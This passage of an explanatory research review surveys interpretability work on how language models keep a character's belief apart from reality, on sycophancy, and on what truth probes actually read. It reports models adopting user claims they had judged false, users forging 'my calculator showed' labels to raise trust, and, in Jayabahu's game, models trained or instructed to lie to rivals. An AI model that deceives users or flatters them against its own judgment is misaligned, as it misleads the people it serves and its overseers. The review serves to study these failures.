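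*Are You Sure You're Sure?* describes this as a late override of a representation that was already correct. But Wang and colleagues found that a strong preference for the right answer never formed when the opinion was present. The opinion came before the question in their experiment, whereas in Tran's the model had already committed to an answer. Tran's experiment gives better evidence that a belief survives, and the two experiments may involve different kinds of sycophancy. The method also shows only what the model is preparing to output, so it can't rule out a representation of the truth elsewhere in the network.

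Kawada and Kellis provide stronger evidence that a model's judgment of a claim does not always determine its answer. They had models check a proposed solution in one conversation and, in another, solve the problem when given the same proposal. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the solutions they had rejected when checking. The models may not have checked the proposals while solving, but in Llama the researchers could read a verdict on them from the activations. Pushing these activations towards the opposite verdict left Llama's answer effectively unchanged, while the same kind of push changed Gemma's.

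So a model may agree with a user without coming to believe the claim. In at least some of these cases, it had the information it needed to disagree but didn't use it. A label identifying the speaker may not help in those cases, because the failure happens between judging the claim and answering.

### Labels that anyone can write

Even a model that used labels perfectly could be given a false one. Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of origin. The claimed origin is the one stated in the text, as in "my calculator showed 137". The role-based origin is the text's place in the conversation, such as the user's turn or the slot for a tool's output. The authenticated origin is one established by something outside the text.

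A claimed origin can't be proof, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes clear. Let T be the text the model reads. The odds that it came from a calculator rather than from a user's imagination are

P(calculator | T) / P(user | T) = [P(calculator) / P(user)] × [P(T | calculator) / P(T | user)]

Suppose calculator reports have a distinctive format that people rarely imitate, so that the last ratio is 50. The format is then good evidence that a report came from a calculator. But once users learn that the format increases trust, they can produce it as often as calculators do. If they do, the ratio falls to 1 and the format provides no evidence.

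More training or a smarter model can't fix this, because a model that sees only T has to respond the same way to two identical texts, wherever they came from. Any extra trust it gives to calculator reports therefore also goes to anyone who can write one. In the experiment with wrong answers, typing "my calculator showed" increased that trust by a median of 17.6 percentage points.

A role offers more protection if software fills the slot for tool output and users can't write there. But the model still receives the role as part of the text. If an attacker can insert the markers that open a tool's slot, or control what the tool returns, the model gives the attacker's text the extra trust meant for the tool.

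Authentication relies on something the attacker doesn't have, such as a secret key. A calculator can use the key to compute a short code from its output and send the two together. Software outside the conversation, which also has the key, recomputes the code and checks that it matches. Without the key, a user has almost no chance of producing a valid code. The software then has to pass the result of the check to the model through a channel the user can't write to, or block unverified reports before the model sees them. Adding the word "verified" to the ordinary text wouldn't work, because users could type that too.

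Authentication shows only where a message came from. An authentic report from a faulty calculator still gives 137 when the answer is 127. Similarly, a valid signature on Anna's message would show that she said the cup is blue, but not whether it is.

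## Where inside a model are a character's belief and reality kept apart?

If Anna thinks a red cup is blue, a model has to keep the two colours apart somewhere in its computation to say correctly both what she thinks and what colour the cup is. Researchers have looked for where this happens by using probes to read information from the model's activations, and by changing the activations to see whether the answer changes.

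*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories in which a character's belief can differ from reality. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ends with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which can be true in the story but false according to the character, or the reverse, or have the same truth value in both.

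They trained a probe on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many of the probes could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Most predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Noor's view agrees with the truth in only half the cases, so a probe on a head that encoded only the statement's truth would score 50 per cent. The better heads must have combined the statement's truth with what Noor saw.

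In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test on 12 models. Their probes could read whether the statement was true from the first layers, but whether the character believed it only from intermediate layers. The probes were 95 per cent accurate on truth even in a model with 70 million parameters, so a shallow cue, such as which milk the story mentioned last, may be enough to judge it. The character's belief was easier to read in larger models, but putting ten random tokens before the statement lowered the probes' accuracy on it. So did specifying that the statement was about the end of the story, which should have helped.

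Both groups then steered the models by changing their activations. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards "true for the character, false in the story". Bortoletto and colleagues added the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong completions. The table shows how often the models correctly reported the character's belief.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
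|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B chat, steered | 97% | 94% | 91% |

DeepSeek improved on false beliefs, but the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed, which makes the gain less impressive. A general shift towards the outdated answer would have the same effect, even if the model were no better at working out what the character saw. Such a shift can't explain the Llama 2 result, where accuracy rose in both versions.

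### Looking back at what a character saw

Probing and steering show that a model has information about a character's belief and that this information can affect its answers, but they don't show how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps with interchange interventions, in which researchers run a model on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

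Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance, so Carla is the second character and coffee is the second drink. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their labels to the stored ones and retrieves the label "second drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

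One of their swaps separates the two retrievals. They took activations from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied them into the last token of the original prompt. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both stories, because the activations at that stage contained only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

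A further lookback handles what characters can see. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model marks that sentence with another label. When it reaches a question about Bob's belief, it uses the label to retrieve information about Carla that helps it answer. This suggests that the model works out at least part of Bob's belief only when asked. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the model retrieves in this step, because their stories had only two characters.

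In these stories each container holds the same drink throughout, so a character may not know what is in it but can't be wrong about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also applies to the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters can hold false beliefs. But researchers need prompts that contain both a false belief and the reality to find out how a model separates the two.

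### Swapping one small part of the internal state

The experiments by Steele and colleagues put the two in direct conflict. Their prompts contain beliefs of two kinds. A *stated* belief comes with its content, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". An *inferred* belief has to be worked out from what the character saw, as when Anna watched Ben paint the cup blue but missed somebody repainting it red. (The paper calls these "asserted" and "derived".)

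The basic intervention needs two prompts. In the first, Anna believes the cup is blue, and the model correctly answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. In the second, she believes it is red. Steele and colleagues copy one small part of the model's internal state from the red prompt into the blue one, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer becomes "red". If it does, that part controls which colour the model reports.

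To define the part precisely, let h be the activations at the relevant token in the blue prompt and h_red the corresponding activations in the red prompt. The swap replaces h with

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_red − h)

The columns of R are a few directions at right angles to one another that define a subspace. Multiplying by RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in this subspace. Steele and colleagues find R with distributed alignment search, which trains R while keeping the model's own parameters fixed, until the swap reliably produces the donor's answer. They then test R on items they didn't use to fit it.

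Transfer measures how well a subspace fitted to one kind of question works on another. For example, transfer is 90 per cent if the subspace flips every answer to the first kind of question and 90 per cent of answers to the second, while a random subspace flips none. Between stated and inferred beliefs, transfer was 74 to 97 per cent in models without chatbot training. The two directions differed more in the chatbot version of Qwen2.5-7B, where transfer was only 47 per cent from stated to inferred beliefs but 89 per cent from inferred to stated.

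Inferred and stated beliefs therefore end up in much the same form, although the model reaches them differently. Changing which painter a character saw flipped an inferred belief in 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a sentence about who saw what never changed a stated belief in Qwen, and changed 5 per cent of them in Mistral-7B. Steele and colleagues attribute the inferred beliefs to the lookback that Prakash and colleagues found, but they did not trace that step in the models they studied.

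They then gave models both colours at once: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They fitted one subspace to questions about Anna's belief and another to questions about the cup. If the part that controls the colour also marked it as a belief, the first subspace should have had little effect on questions about reality. But transfer was 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 89 per cent in Mistral-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 89 per cent from belief to reality and 85 per cent the other way.

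Steele and colleagues call this shared subspace a value slot. It is more like a common format that the model uses at both colour words than a single container, since the swap takes place at whichever word supplies the answer. The swap also worked for materials instead of colours, with 94 per cent transfer in the 14-billion-parameter model.

In layers 1 to 28 of the Qwen2.5-7B chatbot, a probe trained at the colour words could tell with perfect accuracy whether they described a belief or reality. But that information is not in the part of the model's representation that controls which colour it reports. A probe can therefore find a distinction at a place where that distinction has little or no effect on the answer.

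### Choosing which colour to read

The selection between a character's belief and reality happens at the end of the question. If the prompt about Anna's cup ends with "The cup is", without indicating whose view is wanted, models usually answer with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the internal state from a different context, such as one in which somebody believes a bowl is green, and copied it into the last token of this prompt.

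The answer would become "green" if the copied part contained a colour, and "blue", which is what Anna believes, if it contained an instruction to report a belief. It became "blue" every time. The reverse swap was just as reliable. When the copied part came from a statement about reality, the model answered a question about Anna's belief with the real colour. Steele and colleagues call the subspace that selects between belief and reality a router.

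Belief and reality seem to have separate routers. Using the wrong router never recovered more than 28 per cent of the right one's effect, below the 30 per cent limit that Steele and colleagues set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The two subspaces were also nearly orthogonal.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The two sentences appeared in random order, so always repeating the last colour wouldn't work. Every conflicting prompt contained two colours, so copying the only colour available wouldn't work either. Models without chatbot training needed a few worked examples to answer properly, and those examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test. In the Qwen2.5-7B chatbot, a router fitted to "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

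### Models that are too small to answer

Steele and colleagues also tested models of different sizes for this behaviour. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed. Pythia-2.8b favoured the last colour, while Qwen2.5-3B got 87 per cent right but did much better in one order than the other. Three models with about 7 billion parameters succeeded in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

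This ability seems to emerge between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but part of the rise comes from larger models showing it more readily. With four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B also reached 87 per cent, this time regardless of order. Worked examples didn't help it with prompts that set a stated belief against reality, where it learned to rely on the order of the sentences instead. Qwen is the only family in which Steele and colleagues directly compared a failing model with a larger one that succeeded.

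### Fiction, counterfactuals and time

A belief is only one context in which something can be true without being true in reality. A red cup may be green in a painting, or may have been blue yesterday. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models handle these contexts in the same way.

The researchers fitted a router to one kind of context, such as "if things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to others. They scored its effect on a scale where 0 was the effect of a random subspace and 1 was the router's effect on the kind of context it was fitted to. The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, all above the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance for a shared mechanism. Routers fitted to paintings transferred less well than the rest. A router fitted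 to contexts about the past also worked on contexts about the future, which were not in its training data.

A model seems to keep "Anna believes the cup is green" apart from reality in much the same way as "in the painting, the cup is green". This is useful for anyone who wants models to track claims, because the mechanism isn't limited to a few verbs such as "believes" and "says". Finding this mechanism is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model understands what a belief is.

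Contexts can also nest, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". Here models used a separate router but the same value slot as for Alice's present belief. The exception was "might believe", which even capable models often treated as a statement about the actual colour.

One of the companion paper's experiments bears directly on what counts as a model's belief. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They fitted one subspace to the colour the model reported and another to the person it named.

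| Subspace fitted to | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% |

Swapping the first subspace made Qwen report a different colour but still choose the recipient that fitted the original colour. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient 49 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues count a claim as believed only if it affects related tasks as well as direct answers. By that standard, the subspace that controls Qwen's report doesn't contain its belief about the colour, even within the story.

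### Photographs and Python lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tests whether models have machinery specifically for beliefs by comparing beliefs with other things that can go out of date, such as photographs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third version is a Python program that either copies a list before changing it, so the copy keeps the old values, or gives the same list a second name, so both names show the change.

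Researchers swapped the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Heads mostly in layers 29 to 35 indicated whether the belief, photograph or list still matched the current state of things. These were largely the same heads in all three tasks: their effects had a correlation of 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks. Heads mostly in layers 36 to 46 then retrieved the answer.

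The signal also transferred between tasks. A pattern taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief stories did. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with the belief pattern having only 36 per cent of the effect of the code task's own pattern. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a general mechanism for detecting outdated copies, though they don't rule out an additional mechanism for beliefs.

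Something can be out of date without being false, as when a Python list keeps its old values. Sahin and colleagues therefore don't claim that their signal is the one that truth probes pick up.

Their signal also differs from the router. If Alice watches the truck move, a question about her belief is still about a belief, but hers is not out of date. The prompts that Steele and colleagues used to find the belief and reality routers don't separate these cases, because Anna's belief always conflicts with reality. The belief router might therefore select "the colour that differs from reality". One could check this by giving Anna and Ben different false beliefs and seeing whether the model uses a separate router for each.

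Other training may produce a different arrangement. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on sequences from interacting agents. These networks represented each agent's beliefs in a separate subspace. Replacing one agent's belief closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief.

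### Is the fitted subspace the model's own mechanism?

Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that produces a chosen effect, so finding one doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. Steele and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping.

The companion paper's test with paintings gives some reason to worry about this. Two simpler interventions, swapping a single random direction and swapping the average difference between the two contexts, each gave the painting's colour 58 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. Only a fitted subspace gave full control.

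Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear subspaces, compare each one with random subspaces, and find patterns they didn't fit the subspaces to produce. The fitting didn't require a subspace trained on beliefs to control reality too, or the two routers to be distinct.

Their best evidence comes from removing the router's directions from the model's activations during an ordinary run, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut accuracy from 96 per cent to zero on questions about belief, and from 100 to 2 per cent on questions about reality. Removing the other router or a random subspace made almost no difference. This is good evidence that OLMo-2 uses these directions to answer such questions. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy was lower to begin with, at 60 and 77 per cent.

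Copying the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but Qwen failed this check because the copying disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the copied activations differ slightly from any the model would normally produce at that point. The result on Mistral was inconclusive because it was too close to the random baseline.

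The materials are also very limited. The main experiments use a few sentence templates, short names and a small set of colours, with 72 to 96 test items in each comparison of subspaces. Held-out items from the same templates show that a result isn't specific to one cup, but not that it holds for a newspaper article in which six people disagree. Sahin and colleagues also found, without fitting a subspace, that selecting a value and fetching it are partly separate steps, which makes the general picture more credible, but their stories were just as simple.

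### What "reality" means in these experiments

The most important limit is that "reality" here means only what the narrator claims. "In reality the cup is red" is one such claim, so the two routers select between two claims in the prompt. Neither router is necessarily related to what the model learned in training and stored in its weights.

This matters for attempts to make models more truthful. Developers might strengthen the reality router so that a model relies less on what characters and users believe. But if the router selects whatever the text presents as fact, the model would follow the narrator more closely and be more easily misled by a web page that states a falsehood without attributing it to anyone.

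The mechanism may not extend to stored knowledge. In all the experiments that trace how a model retrieves its answer, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to look back at it. But if someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the prompt may not contain the word "Paris" for the model to look back at.

Some intervention studies examine what the model itself knows or believes rather than what a character believes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines models that learned two conflicting facts in training, such as two universities for the same person. It copies activations from prompts without a conflict to find which components make the model prefer one answer. Both facts are in the weights, and the prompt attributes neither to anyone. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report that steering along directions found by truth probes reliably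 changes what large models do.

Kawada and Kellis came closer to testing how a model chooses between a fact it has stored and a claim it attributes to someone. They shifted the model's internal judgment of a proposed solution, but this tested only whether the model used that judgment.

A more direct test would pair a fact the model knows well with two false alternatives, as in "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In reality it is in Madrid." Anna's answer is Rome, the narrator's is Madrid, and the one stored in the model's weights is Paris. Researchers could fit the reality router on cups, as before, and copy it into a question about the tower. If the model then answered Madrid, the router would be selecting the narrator's claim, whereas an answer of Paris would mean it was retrieving stored knowledge.

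The model could reasonably answer Madrid if it took the text for fiction, so the test should also include prompts that ask where the tower is outside the story. Researchers could then look for a subspace of the model's internal state that changes the answer to Paris regardless of what Anna and the narrator say. They would need to check that the same subspace has this effect for many other facts and also affects related tasks, such as planning a trip to the tower. A subspace that passed these tests would be a much better candidate for the model's own belief than one that only changes the answer about a cup from blue to red.

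## Do truth probes read the model's own belief or someone else's claim?

In the experiments with cups, the prompt contained both colours. Truth probes mostly deal with facts that the prompt doesn't supply, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, so they might come closer to reading the model's own belief. But a probe finds whatever property best separates its training examples. If the true statements in those examples are always the ones somebody would make, the probe may be reading either property.

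### How to build a truth probe

Researchers begin with simple statements they have labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token in one chosen layer. Call this list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

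p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The language model doesn't change. The weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction.

Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals and tested them on statements not used in training. Every probe scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same network with random weights. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, but this comparison doesn't show what it was.

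A probe that only detected whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would do very well on ordinary statements but badly on negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe an early probe whose accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. Bao and colleagues argue that such failures are partly due to the models. When they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-70B.

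Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that many probes measure how far a statement lies from a dividing line, and that rescaling this distance to between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the model is 90 per cent sure, and a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't read the model. Sturgeon and colleagues add that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

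The labels also record what researchers know, which may differ from what the model believes. If a model wrongly believes that Bissau is in Congo, training penalises a probe for reading that belief correctly. Probes can still classify a model's false beliefs as true, as they did for most of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

### A method without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels, because people can't label questions they can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, whatever the answer is.

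For each question, CCS makes two texts. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. One obvious difference between their activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe p to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

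L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. With that term alone, the probe could assign 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is near zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. If both are 0.9, the loss is 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's answers then fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent accuracy, but CCS didn't become less accurate. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's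 answers, so the prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers that contradicted its beliefs.

CCS has the same ambiguity as the three doctors, since reversing every answer turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the loss. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested using statements joined with "and" to choose without labels.

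### Any yes-or-no property will do

The more serious problem is that every yes-or-no property of the questions obeys these rules, not just truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0. So probes for "Anna would say yes" and "the question has an even number of letters" can both have zero loss.

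The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. The outcome depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly.

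In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS and two simpler methods now predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations did contain the right answer, but the methods without labels had found Alice's opinion, which was more prominent.

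The probe may not have detected Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word in Alice's opinion. The prompt also said that everyone copies her, which makes her answer the most natural one to write next.

The opinion was harder to copy in another test, where Alice answered questions about the topic of a text but never chose "company", because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer to the last question. When the topic was a company, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. With a model tuned to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods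 picked it up.

The argument about consistency has held up, although the models in both papers are old and the later probes described here use labels. It also extends to stricter tests. Farquhar and colleagues expected that methods with more consistency rules would still find the beliefs of simulated characters, since a character's beliefs are also roughly consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Labels rule out arbitrary properties such as "Banana", but not properties that coincide with truth in the training examples.

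### When Anna is always right

Probes can face the same tie as the direct translator and the human simulator. Suppose researchers train one on 1,000 statements about cups, and Anna would get all of them right. Let T be +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Let A be +1 if Anna would agree with it and −1 if she wouldn't. A probe might use any mixture of the two:

score = aT + bA

In training, A always equals T, so the score is (a + b)T, and the probe classifies every statement correctly as long as a + b is positive. A probe with a = 2 and b = 1 relies mostly on truth, and one with a = 1 and b = 2 relies mostly on Anna, but both have perfect training accuracy.

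The two probes give different answers when somebody repaints a cup behind Anna's back, because then A = −T and the score becomes (a − b)T. The first probe is still right, but the second gets every such statement wrong. If such statements make up 1 per cent of a test, the probes score 100 and 99 per cent, and a researcher could easily dismiss the gap as noise.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this happens. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes every time, so the probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

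The game requires the true bit as the answer with allies and the opposite bit with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. If its AUROC for the truth is x on conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the required answer on those conversations must be 1 − x.

The table shows how well probes in the final layer ranked conversations with rivals by the true bit.

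| Model | Rivals given a false answer | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for playing well | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

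Gemma's score of 0.006 means that its activations rank the conversations almost perfectly, but in reverse. Seen alone, the score could be mistaken for evidence that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The last two models didn't learn the game and gave every rival the same value whatever the bit was. In these models, the probe trained on allies still mostly followed the truth. The ambiguous labels therefore allow a probe to follow the required answer but don't force it to.

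A probe's results also depend on the layer it reads. In the models where the probe reversed, it had ranked the truth perfectly in earlier layers. Jayabahu reports a similar result from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which probes on middle layers usually recovered the model's own knowledge.

Jayabahu advises training truth probes both on contexts where the truth and the required answer agree and on contexts where they differ. The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the benefit of combining them, because the probes trained on both kinds of context also had about twice as many examples. The advice is also hard to follow for a model that nobody has yet caught lying, since it requires labelled examples of deception.

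Related advice is to keep one probe fixed when comparing prompts and to report its results alongside those of retrained probes. With 14 versions of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the probe for each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes classified every ally conversation correctly, but on rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Retraining had changed what the probe measured, and without the fixed probe's result, the low score would have looked like a change in the model.

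Even a probe with a perfect score in this game may be reading a stored copy of a sentence, because the "true" bit is stated in the system prompt, like the narrator's claim in the cup experiments. To reduce this risk, Jayabahu had models work out the bit, for example from the rule that it is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. In an instructed version of Gemma, probes trained on both contexts stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence that the later probes read a conclusion the model worked out. But when Jayabahu applied the probes for the stated bit to this task without retraining, their AUROC in the rewarded Gemma fell as low as 0.282, so they had not found a general signal for truth.

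### What surrounding text does to a truth direction

A belief should respond to evidence, so a probe's score should change when the prompt contains relevant information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that scores did respond to supporting and contradicting sentences. When they moved the activations for a premise along the truth direction, the activations for the conclusion also shifted, which suggests that the model uses this direction to draw inferences. But the scores also often responded to context that should have made no difference.

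A score therefore often means something like "true, given the text so far". If that text is a false claim from a user, a change in the score could mean that the claim persuaded the model or that the model is temporarily going along with it. In Tran's experiments, a fixed probe's score changed with the answer the model settled on. Tran also cites a study of conversations between two models, where one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true.

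Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. They told four models (3 to 12 billion parameters) to support or refute a statement, and recorded the activations just before the answer. They subtracted the activations for the false answer from those for the true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and most alike in middle layers, after which the angle between them levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it, but the contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51.

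These angles are weaker evidence about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests, because reversing every true and false label would flip both directions and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. The result is still a reason for caution when using a probe trained on bare sentences in the middle of a long conversation.

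### Familiar fiction and invented facts

Fiction also helps separate what is true from what people say. People often write that Bikini Bottom, the cartoon character SpongeBob's home, is in the Pacific Ocean. If a truth probe measured only how often people say something, it should have trouble telling such statements from facts.

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar fiction with invented statements that no model could have read, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. In the activations of 16 models, the invented statements were close to factual ones, while the fictional statements were farther away. Fiction also differs from fact in its spelling patterns, but these differences didn't explain the distances well. The spelling differences were largest for word definitions, where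 fiction was closest to fact in the activations.

The researchers then retrained the probe with either the invented or the fictional statements relabelled as true, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true. In a separate test without probes, they put 100 of the same invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked the models about real facts. The table gives the losses as a share of the true statements tested.

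| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fiction | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Definitions of words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Relabelling invented statements as true disrupted the probe more in every comparison, but the effect was large only for word definitions, where the probe stopped recognising 47 per cent of the truths it had originally recognised. For cities, relabelling random numbers as true had almost as large an effect (1.8 per cent) as relabelling invented statements.

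Dies and colleagues call these losses retractions of belief, but the probe test changed only the probe, not the model, so its losses show how close the invented statements are to true ones. The prompt test does measure the model's answers, but it had no control with 100 ordinary statements, so some of the loss may come from the prompt's length.

The models' activations separate familiar fiction from fact, which is encouraging because it means they contain more than a record of what people often write. But invented statements lie close to facts, so a probe can easily treat a plausible sentence about something that doesn't exist as true.

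Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute part of this problem to giving probes only two options. Ordinary probes confidently classified many invented statements as true or false. The researchers trained separate probes for true, false and neither, using all the words of a statement, and combined them. The combined probe was more accurate and worked better on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The directions for true and false weren't exact opposites. But all the examples of "neither" contained made-up names, so the "neither" probe may detect unfamiliar words rather than a lack of knowledge.

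### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that none is enough alone.

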